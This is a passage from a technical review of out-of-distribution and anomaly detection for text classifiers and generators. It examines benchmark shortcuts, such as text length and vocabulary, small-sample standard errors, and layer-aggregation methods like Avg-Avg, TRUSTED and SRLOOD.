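| Yelp business reviews | Far | 133 | 99.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | Far | 231 | 99.8% |
| Texts in other languages | Distinct | 19 | 99.6% |

Only the headlines, and to a lesser extent the tweets, still leave room to compare methods.

For the second suite, Baran and colleagues created semantic shift by training on newsgroup posts about one subject (computers, politics or sport) and testing on the other two. For background shift they used SST-2, IMDB and Yelp. MSP's AUROCs were again lower on background shift (76% to 92%) than on semantic shift (90% to 96%). But the nearest-neighbour distance beat MSP on all 12 pairs, so the trade-off between the two kinds of shift applies mainly to scores computed from a classifier's output.

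Tests with the same type of shift can differ in difficulty. A politics post is a semantic shift for a classifier of sports posts, and so is a headline from an unseen category for a headline classifier. The best detector had an AUROC of 98.0% on the posts and 80.1% on the headlines.

Another test is particularly relevant to fine-grained detection. Baran and colleagues made nonsense headlines by drawing words at random from real ones in the ID categories, keeping the number of words in each. Vocabulary, subject and length are unchanged, so a detector has to distinguish these headlines from real ones by how the words fit together. A person would reject them immediately, but the nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 67.6%, and the other seven detectors were between 50% and 61%.

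### Shortcuts

Most pairs of datasets differ in ways their builders didn't intend, and length is the easiest of these differences to exploit by accident. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* shows this with the total log-probability of a text, which sums the log-probabilities of its tokens instead of averaging them. If each token contributes about −3.5, a 230-token IMDB review totals −805, while a 19-token SST-2 sentence totals about −67. When the training data are IMDB reviews, nearly every SST-2 sentence therefore looks more probable than the training data.

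The AUROC in that experiment was close to zero, which means that the score separated the two datasets almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. If SST-2 were the ID data and IMDB the OOD data, the same score would presumably get an excellent AUROC while still measuring little more than length.

Text length may also affect the results of Baran and colleagues. Among the far-OOD sets, SST-2 was the hardest for seven of the eight detectors, and it is the only one whose texts are as short as the headlines. Baran and colleagues suggest that short texts give a detector too little information. But IMDB and Yelp reviews could also be easier to detect because they are 13 to 23 times as long as anything in the training data. Cutting the reviews to ten words would help separate the two explanations.

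Vocabulary is another shortcut. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tested this by training a logistic regression to tell ID from OOD texts using only the words they contain, regardless of order. This "oracle" learns from labelled examples of the OOD data, so comparing it with a detector isn't fair, but it shows how well words alone can separate ID from OOD texts. Its AUROC was between 96.7% and 100% on the 12 background pairs and 99.6% on DBpedia. It was much lower only on HuffPost news, at 72.0%, where MSP did better.

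In 13 of the 14 pairs, a method could succeed without using grammar or context, so a high score on those pairs isn't evidence that a detector uses more than vocabulary. This doesn't prove that detectors don't use meaning, because words also indicate a text's subject, and the subject is a legitimate way to tell a restaurant review from a film review.

Punctuation and layout can work in the same way. The chat dialogues in Samsum, one of the summarisation sets, put a speaker's name and a colon before each turn, and many CNN stories open with "(CNN)". A detector that reacts to such marks is still useful if the OOD text in deployment has them too, but its score may not carry over to text without them.

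Some test sets remove the shortcuts on purpose. In one, annotators reversed the sentiment of IMDB reviews with as few changes as possible, so subject, length and style stay almost the same. Perplexity had an AUROC of 53.5% on these reviews, MSP 63.7% and the word-based oracle 77.5%. However, it is doubtful that the rewritten reviews are OOD. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* counts them as a semantic shift because the link between words and labels has changed. But each one is still a positive or negative film review, so it would be in-distribution under Zhou and colleagues' definition.

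### Requests to virtual assistants

Intent datasets avoid many of these shortcuts because all their texts are short requests in a similar style. An intent is what a user wants done, such as freezing a bank account. CLINC150, published in 2019, contains 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten domains, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests that match none of them, so the shift is semantic, with little change in style. Crowd workers wrote some of the out-of-scope requests by mistake while trying to express one of the 150 intents, and wrote others in response to prompts on unrelated topics.

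By AUROC, CLINC150 is no longer very hard, as the 97.9% of a fine-tuned BERT showed in 2021.

BANKING77 is narrower, with 13,083 customer questions about online banking sorted into 77 intents. Some intents are hard to tell apart, such as one for cards that have not arrived and another for how long delivery takes. The dataset has no out-of-scope questions, so researchers create them by holding out intents. BANKING77-OOS keeps 50 intents and holds out 27, and a similar version of CLINC150 holds out intents within a single domain. The held-out questions in both are much closer to the training data than most of the out-of-scope requests in the original CLINC150.

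The difficulty of such a test depends on which intents are missing. If a held-out intent closely resembles one in the training set, even a person might confuse the two. This may partly explain why the FPR95 of Podolskiy and colleagues' best detector varied so much between random splits. Two papers that hold out different intents from the same dataset have therefore run different tests.

### Summarisation and translation

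For text generation, the standard set-ups come from Ren and colleagues, and Hofmann and colleagues reuse them. The summarisation benchmark compares XSUM, the in-distribution dataset, with two near-OOD news datasets (CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom) and two far-OOD datasets (Reddit posts and Samsum dialogues). Ren and colleagues also used ForumSum, a dataset of forum threads. Hofmann and colleagues leave it out because they report that it has since been retracted, so averages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

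The far-OOD sets were already easy, and the attention-pooling detector of Hofmann and colleagues has since reduced the FPR95 on CNN and Daily Mail articles to 12.9%. Its largest version averaged an AUROC of 99.4% across the four sets. The summarisation benchmark is therefore nearing saturation as well, at least with these OOD sets.

Detection is much harder for translation. The ID data are English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a translation competition. Five OOD sets come from OPUS, a collection of translated texts: software documentation, the Koran, law, medicine and film subtitles. Three more come from news articles and reader discussions that the competition used for testing. The best detector in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments had an average AUROC of 77.4% and an FPR95 of 70.4%. On legal text, none of their detectors trained only on ID data exceeded an AUROC of 65.0%.

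Part of the reason may be that some OOD labels are questionable. The WMT15 training data include European Parliament proceedings and United Nations documents, which resemble legal text and may explain why the legal set shares so many words with the training data. A detector that accepts a sentence from a European directive may be correct if the translation model was trained on many similar sentences. Settling this would require checking whether translation quality falls on the accepted sentences.

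### Topics and sentiments as anomalies

Benchmarks for text anomaly detection also come from classification datasets. The builder treats one or more classes as normal, trains a detector on those alone, and mixes another class into the test data as anomalies. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) made eight such sets for *NLP-ADBench*. The anomalies are world news, entertainment news, articles about food, messages expressing fear, spam emails, spam text messages, and negative reviews of films and businesses. They also removed links, HTML tags and duplicate texts, which eliminates some shortcuts a detector could use. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) is larger, with 12 sets, and was last revised in August 2026. Xiao and Fan note that the earlier text benchmarks they reviewed also reuse classification datasets.

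The choice of anomalous class is often arbitrary. In AG News, a set of short news items, Li and colleagues treat world news as anomalous and sport, business and technology as normal. Two of the anomalies they present as representative are reports on American and Indian stock markets, which read like ordinary business news. A detector that classifies them as normal gets a lower score, although that classification seems reasonable.

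Xiao and Fan treat the emails of two Enron employees as normal and those from accounts with a single email as anomalous. Each of the two employees presumably always signs with the same name, so a detector could do well by recognising signatures.

The benchmark datasets differ widely in difficulty. The best of 19 methods tested by Li and colleagues had an AUROC of 97.3% on BBC entertainment news, 83.2% on food articles and 73.7% on negative film reviews. The best method also depended on the type of anomaly. On spam text messages, a detector trained to detect replaced words reached 94.0%, while the method that was best on most other datasets reached 71.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to visible signs of spam, such as phone numbers and odd formatting, so the result supports token-level detection only for anomalies with such visible signs.

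### Token-labelled sets

None of these benchmarks marks which words are anomalous. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection*, therefore labelled three sets word by word:

| Dataset | Anomalies | Anomalous texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | Injected gibberish | 393 | 4,518 |
| Restaurant reviews | Words of complaint | 50 | 1,100 |
| Grammar | Grammatical errors | 30 | 300 |

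The first set, which Cao and colleagues call "SMS Spam", apparently contains no spam. They took text messages from *NLP-ADBench* and inserted strings such as "jasdhnjsdb" into some of the normal ones. The set has 4,518 messages, exactly the number of normal messages in the original. Scores on it therefore measure how well a detector finds corrupted characters, not spam. A useful baseline would be to check each message against a list of known words, which would probably catch most of the gibberish but also flag a good deal of texting slang.

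The restaurant reviews come from Google Maps and are all of one restaurant. Cao and colleagues counted positive reviews as normal only if they had no grammatical errors, but they don't mention this condition for negative reviews. If the negative reviews contain more errors, a detector can raise its score by detecting bad grammar instead of negative sentiment. The grammar set tests grammatical form directly, using sentences from a collection of correct and incorrect versions, but it is very small.

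### Is negative sentiment out-of-distribution?

Treating negative reviews as anomalies is an established practice. *ADBench* (2022), a general benchmark of 57 datasets, did so with Amazon and IMDB reviews. These reviews meet both definitions of OOD, being improbable under the training data and belonging to a class it lacks, only because the benchmark's builders removed every complaint from that data. Ordinary reviews include plenty of complaints, and a restaurant owner who wants to find them would do better with a sentiment classifier, which learns from labelled examples of both positive and negative reviews.

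The best argument for these sets is diagnostic. Praise and criticism of the same restaurant share a source, a subject and roughly a style, so they test whether a detector notices a change of meaning when little else changes. The results depend heavily on what people are reviewing:

- On IMDB film reviews, Xiao and Fan averaged AUROC over ten detectors for each of 33 kinds of text embedding. The averages ranged from 44% to 56%, so some embeddings made criticism look slightly more normal than praise.
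- On the shorter SST-2 reviews, the highest average was 72%, compared with 98% for topics in DBpedia.
- On Yelp business reviews, the best method of Li and colleagues had an AUROC of 94.5%. The same method had 64.7% on film reviews.
- On the restaurant reviews of Cao and colleagues, the best document-level AUROC was 95.9%.

This is probably because complaints about a business bring in new subjects, such as cold food, rude staff or refunds, while a bad film review discusses the same plots and actors as a good one. If so, the restaurant set partly tests whether a detector notices a change of topic. A high score there does not show that a detector recognises disapproval, and it is weak evidence about OOD detection in general.

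### How to read a score from a small test set

The small size of the token-labelled sets also limits what they can show. Cao and colleagues use half of the normal texts for training and everything else for testing. For grammar, this leaves 135 normal and 30 anomalous sentences. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates how much an AUROC would vary if one drew new test sets of the same size. With m anomalous texts, n normal texts and an AUROC of A, the standard error is

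SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the probability that two random anomalous texts both score higher than the same normal text, and Q₂ the probability that one anomalous text scores higher than two random normal texts.

For an AUROC of 0.73, Q₁ is 0.575, Q₂ is 0.616 and A² is 0.533. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.20, 1.22 and 11.14. Their sum divided by 30 × 135 is 0.0031, and the square root is 0.056. A 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.84.

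The same calculation can be applied to the actual document-level scores of TokenCore, the detector that Cao and colleagues propose:

| Dataset | Anomalous and normal test texts | AUROC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 393 and about 2,062 | 58.6% | 1.6 points |
| Restaurant reviews | 50 and 525 | 95.9% | 2.0 points |
| Grammar | 30 and 135 | 65.5% | 5.9 points |

TokenCore's closest competitor, LUNAR, scored 95.9% on the reviews and 65.8% on grammar. Detectors tested on the same texts tend to make the same mistakes, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. But even if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the difference on grammar would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The observed gap is only about 0.25 points, so these results don't show which detector is better.

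Ten times as many anomalous sentences would reduce the standard error on grammar from 5.9 to 2.7 points, while ten times as many normal sentences would reduce it only to 5.5.

AUPRC needs a different correction. Anomalies make up 8.7% of the SMS set, but half of the normal messages go into training, so their share of the test data is higher:

393 / (393 + 2,062) ≈ 0.16

The chance level for AUPRC here is about 0.16, so TokenCore's 0.207 is about 1.3 times chance. Using 8.7% as the baseline would make it look like 2.4 times. Three of the seven detectors scored slightly below 0.16. Results on the film reviews in *NLP-ADBench* can be misread in the same way. Negative reviews are 5.6% of the whole set but 16.6% of the test data, so one BERT-based detector's AUPRC of 0.166 is no better than chance.

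Standard errors of this kind cover only the choice of texts within a dataset, and the choice of datasets can matter more. In the translation test, the attention-pooling detector of Hofmann and colleagues beat the nearest-neighbour distance by an average of 3.0 points of AUROC over the eight OOD sets when both used the generated translation. It was ahead on five sets and behind on three, with differences from +9.9 to −7.7 points. If the eight sets were a random sample of possible domains, the average lead would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. They are not a random sample, and Hofmann and colleagues say it is unclear how well results on particular datasets indicate a general ability to detect OOD text.

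## How much is gained by using more tokens and more layers?

A 12-layer encoder produces 360 token embeddings for a text of 30 tokens, but a detector that scores only the final [CLS] vector uses just one of them. Several methods from 2021 to 2024 use more of the network but still reduce each text to a few summary vectors or scores. Researchers tested these methods almost entirely on BERT, RoBERTa and similar encoders, usually fine-tuned as classifiers, so the results may not carry over to today's much larger generative models.

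### Averaging all tokens in all layers

Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the simplest of these methods, Avg-Avg. It averages the token vectors within each layer and then averages the layers. If hᵢⱼ is the vector of token j after layer i, a text of n tokens in a model of L layers gets the embedding

z = (1/L) Σᵢ [(1/n) Σⱼ hᵢⱼ]

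The detector then computes the Mahalanobis distance of z as usual. This requires no further training and almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced all the vectors.

To separate the effect of tokens from that of layers, Chen, Bi and colleagues compared four versions on a fine-tuned RoBERTa. These are averages over the four ID datasets in the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues:

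| Tokens | Layers | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | Last | 96.7% | 17.4% |
| All | Last | 97.0% | 14.8% |
| [CLS] | All | 97.4% | 13.3% |
| All | All | 99.3% | 3.1% |

Using all tokens lowers FPR95 by 2.6 points and using all layers lowers it by 4.2, but doing both lowers it by 14.3. This is probably because either change alone adds vectors with little new information. By the last layer, fine-tuning has adapted all the token vectors to the classification task. In the first layers, the [CLS] vector contains little information from the rest of the text. The additional information is probably in the ordinary tokens' vectors from earlier layers, which only the average over all tokens and layers includes.

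Probing classifiers show the same pattern. They predicted a text's length with 48.6% accuracy from the final [CLS] vector, 61.7% from all tokens in the last layer, 67.7% from [CLS] in all layers, and 91.3% from the Avg-Avg embedding.

By averaging the layers, Avg-Avg also reduces the influence of those closest to the classifier, where fine-tuning probably has the most effect. Each layer adds an update to the vectors it receives, so the first layer's update is present in all 12 outputs and the last layer's in only one. If we ignore the rescaling in BERT-type models, the update from layer i has a weight of (13 − i)/12 in the average, which is 1 for the first layer and 1/12 for the last.

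The benefit depends heavily on the type of shift. For a classifier trained on SST-2, Avg-Avg raised AUROC on two background shifts, from 69.9% to 97.6% on IMDB and from 75.5% to 82.3% on customer reviews. On semantic shifts it made almost no difference, raising AUROC from 83.4% to 83.8% on unseen news categories and from 97.6% to 97.9% on out-of-scope CLINC requests. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning removes background features and sharpens the differences between classes.

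However, length could explain a good part of the 28-point gain, because IMDB reviews are about 12 times as long as SST-2 sentences and the Avg-Avg embedding makes length much easier to recover. SST-2 also accounts for two thirds of the average improvement in FPR95 on the main benchmark, since its FPR95 fell from 48.8% to 10.7%.

The exact choice of layers matters less. Chen, Bi and colleagues used the test data to search for the best set, which had seven layers and gave an AUROC only 0.3 points higher than using all 12.

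### Data depth

Averaging layers could produce embeddings that do not form the elliptical cloud the Mahalanobis distance assumes. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) therefore replace that distance with a data depth, which measures how central a point is within a set of points.

In one dimension, depth is a matter of counting. If 30% of the training points lie below a new point and 70% lie above it, its depth is the smaller share, 0.30. The median has a depth of 0.5, and a point beyond all the training data has a depth of 0. For vectors, the method picks K random directions, measures the depth along each, and averages the results. With the sign flipped so that higher means OOD, the score is

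s(x) = −(1/K) Σₖ min{Fₖ(x), 1 − Fₖ(x)}

where Fₖ(x) is the share of training vectors that lie at or below x along direction k. A text with depths of 0.30, 0.04 and 0.50 along three directions scores −0.28. The highest possible score is 0, for a text outside the training data in every direction.

Depth can be computed without a covariance matrix or any assumption about the shape of the training distribution. But it uses only ranks, so once a text is outside the training data along a direction, moving it further out doesn't change its rank in that direction.

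It also weights the axes differently from the Mahalanobis score. In the earlier example, the embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along the other, so two texts that are each two units from the mean, one along each axis, get Mahalanobis scores of 1 and 16. Along a direction halfway between the axes, both texts are 1.41 units from the mean and the training data have a standard deviation of 1.46, so the texts have the same depth in that direction. In 768 dimensions, nearly every random direction mixes many axes, and the axes with the widest spread dominate. This helps detection when OOD text stands out along the wide axes but hurts it when the text stands out along the narrow ones.

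The full detector, called TRUSTED, averages one vector per layer and computes the depth of the result among training texts of the predicted class. Colombo and colleagues tested it with three encoders, three random seeds and several stages of fine-tuning, 1,440 configurations in all. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | Last layer | All layers, joined end to end | All layers, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
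| Mahalanobis | 93.8% | 90.4% | 81.2% |
| Depth | 92.6% | 96.1% | 97.0% |

On the last layer alone, depth is slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance, so the improvement requires both depth and the extra layers. The improvement is fairly small by a stricter measure. When the threshold catches 95% of OOD texts, the share of ID texts wrongly flagged (the reverse of FPR95) fell from 19.8% to 15.4%. With TREC questions as the ID data, the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer was still better, with an AUROC of 99.0% against 97.6%. It also overtook TRUSTED on RoBERTa after more than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

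The table contradicts the Avg-Avg result. On largely the same datasets, averaging the layers improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance for Chen, Bi and colleagues but made it much worse for Colombo and colleagues. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the averaged vectors are too far from a Gaussian distribution, but that should have affected Avg-Avg as well. Token averaging doesn't explain the difference either, because [CLS] vectors from all layers also outperformed the last layer in the Avg-Avg experiments.

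Another possible explanation is the covariance matrix, which Colombo and colleagues estimate separately for each class. Their 20 Newsgroups data have about 750 training texts per class, and the vectors have 768 dimensions, so the matrix has no inverse without correction. But the last layer would have the same problem. The conflict remains unexplained, and anyone who combines the Mahalanobis distance with averaged layers should first test the combination on their own data.

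### Combining the scores of all layers

A detector can score each layer separately instead of merging the layers into one vector. The best layer alone would often be enough, but it is hard to know in advance which layer that is. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024) computed three scores at every layer of a classifier trained on SST-2. The last layer was rarely the best, and the best layer changed with the OOD dataset.

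In *VI-OOD*, Zhan, Liu and Wu (2024) examined a 24-layer RoBERTa, also trained on SST-2, with newsgroup posts as the OOD text. All four scores they tried, including MSP and energy, worked best on the middle layers, around 9 to 13. They attribute this to the information that classifier training discards. They therefore train the model to reconstruct a weighted mix of its own layers while it learns to classify, and the weights are learned too.

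The best layer also varies in models without fine-tuning. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, found that the [CLS] vector from BERT's last layer worked best on SST-2. On CLINC150, layer 7 was best for [CLS] and layer 1 was best for averaged token vectors.

They also introduced an early way to combine layers. Their detector computes a Mahalanobis distance at each of 12 layers and passes the 12 distances to a one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around normal data. On CLINC150, this raised BERT's AUROC from 64.6% for the best single layer to 76.7%.

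That comparison overstates the value of extra layers, because the single-layer version did not use the Mahalanobis distance. With 12 Euclidean distances instead, AUROC was only 55.3%. Ren, Fort and colleagues reached 75.5% on CLINC with a pretrained BERT and the plain Mahalanobis distance, though they used the intent labels. So most of the gain here may come from the choice of distance.

Darrin and colleagues developed the idea into a general procedure that uses no OOD data. The detector first scores a text at every layer against every training class, and does the same for a reference set of training texts. For each class, it then treats the 12 layer scores as a new vector and measures how unusual that vector is among those of the reference texts. The final score is the lowest result over all classes.

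Any anomaly detector can do the comparison. One option is an isolation forest, which divides the data with random cuts and treats a point as anomalous if it takes only a few cuts to separate it from the rest. Another is data depth, now applied to the layer scores. For a benchmark, Darrin and colleagues built about 180 pairs of datasets in four languages, with up to 150 classes. The longer 2023 version of the paper adds an oracle that picks the best single layer for each test. Average AUROCs were:

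| Score at each layer | Last layer | Mean of layer scores | Isolation forest | Depth | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92% | 74% | 94% | 81% | 95% |
| Cosine | 92% | 93% | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| Depth | 66% | 84% | 89% | 82% | 90% |

The cosine score measures the angle between a text's embedding and that of the most similar training text.

The isolation forest comes within one to three points of the oracle for all three scores. Averaging a score across layers can be much worse than using the last layer alone, probably because the scores have different spreads at different layers. Suppose ID texts score 800 ± 100 at one layer and 750 ± 10 at another, and the two scores are independent. A text that scores 800 at both layers is five standard deviations above the ID mean at the second. But its average score is only half a standard deviation above the ID mean, because the averages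 for ID texts are 775 ± 50.

Combining layers can beat the oracle because the oracle can use only one layer. A text can have ordinary scores at layers 6 and 7 and still be unusual if those scores normally rise and fall together but don't in this text.

The best result, from cosine scores combined by depth, needs independent confirmation. The share of ID texts wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD texts averaged 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.15. That is about the largest standard deviation possible for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean, and it requires nearly all values to be close to 0 or 1. So the detector must have been almost perfect in most tests and failed almost completely in a few, which is strange for a benchmark of varying difficulty.

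The published definition also compares each reference text with a training set that contains it. Taken literally, this gives every reference text a cosine similarity of 1 at every layer, so implementations should exclude the reference texts from that set.

The benchmark always takes its OOD text from a different dataset, so it does not test unseen classes from the same source. Cho, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, did test this, by holding out half of the intents in CLINC150 and BANKING77. They compared the score of a single layer with a simple combination of scores from all layers. For an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, FPR95 was:

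| Dataset | Score | Single layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Cosine | 39.0% | 37.2% |
| CLINC150 | Mahalanobis | 39.3% | 40.1% |
| BANKING77 | Cosine | 55.6% | 52.5% |
| BANKING77 | Mahalanobis | 56.2% | 60.5% |

On near-OOD requests, using more layers helped slightly with one score and hurt with the other. Cho and colleagues gained more from the layers by training the model to use them. Their method, LaCL, compresses each layer's averaged token vector from 768 numbers to 64 and joins the 12 results into one vector. Training pulls requests with the same intent together and penalises shared information between neighbouring layers. On CLINC150 this lowered FPR95 to 26.6%. The best of the other training methods they tested reached 34.2% with one layer and 30.5% with all layers.

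More recent work mostly concerns related problems. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) trained small classifiers on individual layers of large language models. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied widely between datasets and models. The classifiers learned from labelled hallucinations, and an OOD detector has no equivalent labels.

For images, Darrin and colleagues reported that the last layer was usually good enough. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), however, found consistent gains from intermediate layers, especially in models like CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that how much hidden layers help can depend on whether the shift is semantic.

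Using more tokens and layers may be less necessary in large language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which a simple cosine distance was highly effective, and attributes this to embeddings that spread evenly in all directions.

### The shape of attention

A transformer also computes attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token when a layer updates it. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) uses these weights instead of the embeddings. BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so every text yields 144 tables of weights, called attention maps.

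The method turns each attention map into a graph whose points are the tokens. The distance between two tokens is one minus the larger of the two attention weights between them, so strong attention means a short distance. The method then raises a threshold from zero and connects every pair of tokens whose distance is below it.

Suppose the distances between three tokens are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Each token starts as a separate piece. Two merge at 0.4 and the third joins them at 0.7, so the pieces that disappear have lifetimes of 0.4 and 0.7. In larger graphs, rings of tokens can also form holes that later fill in. The method records the lifetimes of pieces, holes and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and summarises them by their size and entropy, which measures how evenly they are distributed. This gives 12 numbers per map, or 1,728 per text.

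The ID data were the headlines and abstracts of HuffPost articles on politics and entertainment. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROCs were:

| OOD text | Attention, pretrained | [CLS], pretrained | Attention, fine-tuned | [CLS], fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.0% | 79.9% | 95.0% | 81.4% |
| CNN and Daily Mail abstracts | 56.3% | 89.7% | 52.1% | 94.9% |
| HuffPost business news | 54.3% | 63.8% | 56.8% | 88.5% |

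The attention features work well on far-OOD text and are close to chance on the other two sets. After examining individual texts, Pollano and colleagues concluded that the features reflect sentence structure and flow, not what the words mean. The film reviews the detector flagged most confidently were full of dots and asterisks. The CNN abstracts it missed were about unrelated subjects, such as a dust storm in Belarus, but had the same structure and length as HuffPost abstracts. The [CLS] vector had the opposite weakness and confused film reviews with news about films.

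These features may largely measure text length. A graph of n tokens has n − 1 merges, and if all the lifetimes are equal, their entropy is log₂(n − 1). That is 4.9 for a text of 30 tokens and 7.8 for one of 230, the average length of an IMDB review. A comparison on film reviews cut to the length of the abstracts would show how much structure contributes beyond length.

### What an average over tokens still loses

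Additional layers can recover information that the last layer has discarded, but they do not prevent averaging from cancelling or diluting shifts. If opposite shifts cancel within every layer, each layer's average stays the same, and no combination of those averages can reveal the difference.

In the earlier example of dilution, one token in 100 is six standard deviations out and moves the average by only 0.6 of the average's standard deviation. If the same token were equally abnormal in all 12 layers and the noise in each layer were independent, averaging the layers would raise the shift to 0.6 × √12, or about 2.1 standard deviations. But each layer builds its vectors from those of the layer before, so the noise in different layers is similar. With a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the shift rises only from 0.60 to 0.63.

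LaCL also averages the tokens in each layer before it compresses and joins the results. Its training adjusts the encoder too, which could make the averages more informative, but the compression can use only the information left after averaging. Methods that take the [CLS] vector from each layer avoid a plain average, but they depend on how much information about the odd token has reached [CLS]. The attention features do not average token vectors, but they do not record which words are present, so all 1,728 numbers stay the same if one word replaces another without changing the attention weights.

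## Does it help to represent who did what to whom separately?

Averaging over all the tokens of a text can hide an unusual detail, but a detector can average over smaller groups of tokens instead. SRLOOD, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023 and published at a conference in May 2024, groups tokens by their role in an event. It keeps one vector for whoever acts, one for the action and one for whatever the action affects, and joins all three to the usual [CLS] vector. SRLOOD improved average results on a standard benchmark, but nearly all of the gain came from the two weakest scores, and the experiments do not show that separating the roles caused it.

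### Semantic roles

Semantic role labelling is the task of finding the events in a sentence and the part each phrase plays in them. In "Warren bought the stock", an example from the University of Washington's *Natural Language Processing (CSE 517)* slides, "bought" is the verb (V), "Warren" is the agent (A0) and "the stock" is the patient (A1), the thing the action affects. The labels depend on meaning, not word order, so Warren is still the agent in "The stock was bought by Warren".

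These labels come from PropBank, an inventory of verbs and their roles that also labels things like time, place and negation. SRLOOD uses only A0, V and A1. In "They sold the stock to Warren", its role vectors cover "they", "sold" and "the stock" but not "Warren". In "Warren did not buy the stock", they leave out "not".

Zou and colleagues see this selectiveness as an advantage because it removes punctuation and filler words, which they regard as noise. But it removes them only partly, because the embedding of "Warren" also reflects the surrounding words and punctuation, and the [CLS] vector still covers the whole text.

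### How SRLOOD works

An off-the-shelf labeller first marks the roles in each text. It follows the design of Shi and Lin (2019), in *Simple BERT Models for Relation Extraction and Semantic Role Labeling*. RoBERTa-large then computes the token embeddings, and three extra transformer layers on top of it update them. SRLOOD averages the results within each role and joins the averages to the [CLS] vector:

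h = (h_CLS ; μ_A0 ; μ_V ; μ_A1)

Each part has 1,024 numbers, so h has 4,096. The formula appears twice in the paper, each time with μ_A0 in both the second and last places. This is probably a misprint, because the surrounding text lists all three roles. If the code followed the printed formula, the detector would have no vector for the patient.

The training loss has three terms:

L = α₁ L_ID + α₂ L_margin + α₃ L_SSL

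The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are 1, 3 and 1. L_ID is the ordinary classification loss. L_margin is the contrastive loss that Zhou and colleagues had applied to the [CLS] vector, here applied to h:

L_margin = (1/md) Σᵢ [ (1/|P(i)|) Σₚ ‖hᵢ − hₚ‖² + (1/|N(i)|) Σₙ max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hₙ‖²) ]

Here m is the number of texts and d is the length of h. P(i) contains the texts p in the same class as text i, and N(i) contains the texts n from other classes. The first sum pulls texts of the same class together, and the second pushes texts of different classes apart until their squared distance reaches the margin ξ. If ξ is 4, a pair from different classes at a squared distance of 3 adds 1 to the second sum, and a pair at 5 adds nothing.

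L_SSL comes from a role-prediction task. During training, SRLOOD hides a random share of the token vectors in a role (30% for film reviews, 50% for newsgroup posts and questions) before they enter the extra layers. A small classifier then predicts from the role's average whether it belongs to the agent, the verb or the patient. This is meant to make the role vectors informative even when some words are missing.

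For a new text, the system runs the labeller, builds h and applies an ordinary score. The Mahalanobis distance uses class means and a covariance matrix computed from ID validation texts. Because this matrix may have no inverse, Zou and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which gives no weight to directions in which the validation texts do not vary. With a small validation set, the score could therefore omit the direction in which an OOD text is unusual.

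### Where the improvement comes from

Zou and colleagues tested SRLOOD on the four ID datasets of Zhou and colleagues' benchmark and averaged five training runs. The main comparison is with the same RoBERTa-large model trained with the margin loss on [CLS] alone:

| Score | AUROC, [CLS] alone | AUROC, SRLOOD | FPR95, [CLS] alone | FPR95, SRLOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.0% | 94.8% | 33.7% | 24.7% |
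| Energy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 31.0% | 20.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 99.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Cosine | 99.0% | 99.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Average | 96.4% | 97.3% | 17.6% | 12.4% |

MSP and energy account for about 94% of the drop in average FPR95. Someone choosing a detector from this table would use the Mahalanobis distance. With that detector, SRLOOD gains 0.9 points on a benchmark with almost no room for improvement.

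With the Mahalanobis distance, SRLOOD's gain over the simpler method comes mostly from newsgroup posts, where FPR95 fell from 6.0% to 0.8%. On TREC-10 questions it fell from 0.4% to 0%, and on IMDB it was 0% for both methods. (The main results table gives 0.7% for SRLOOD on IMDB, but the printed average of 0.8% is consistent only with the 0% in the detailed table.) On SST-2, FPR95 rose from 0.6% to 2.2%, and SRLOOD accepted 7.8% of the MNLI sentence pairs as film reviews, compared with 0.4% for the simpler method. With the cosine score, SRLOOD did worse on both film-review datasets, raising FPR95 from 1.7% to 6.5% on SST-2 and from 0.2% to 4.8% on IMDB.

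The newsgroup result is the best evidence for SRLOOD. But Uppaal and colleagues did about as well on a similar test using one vector per text and no fine-tuning, so representing roles separately may be compensating for harm caused by fine-tuning.

An ablation, which adds the components one at a time, gives these FPR95s on IMDB:

| Version | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
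| Margin loss on [CLS] alone | 46.3% | 52.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
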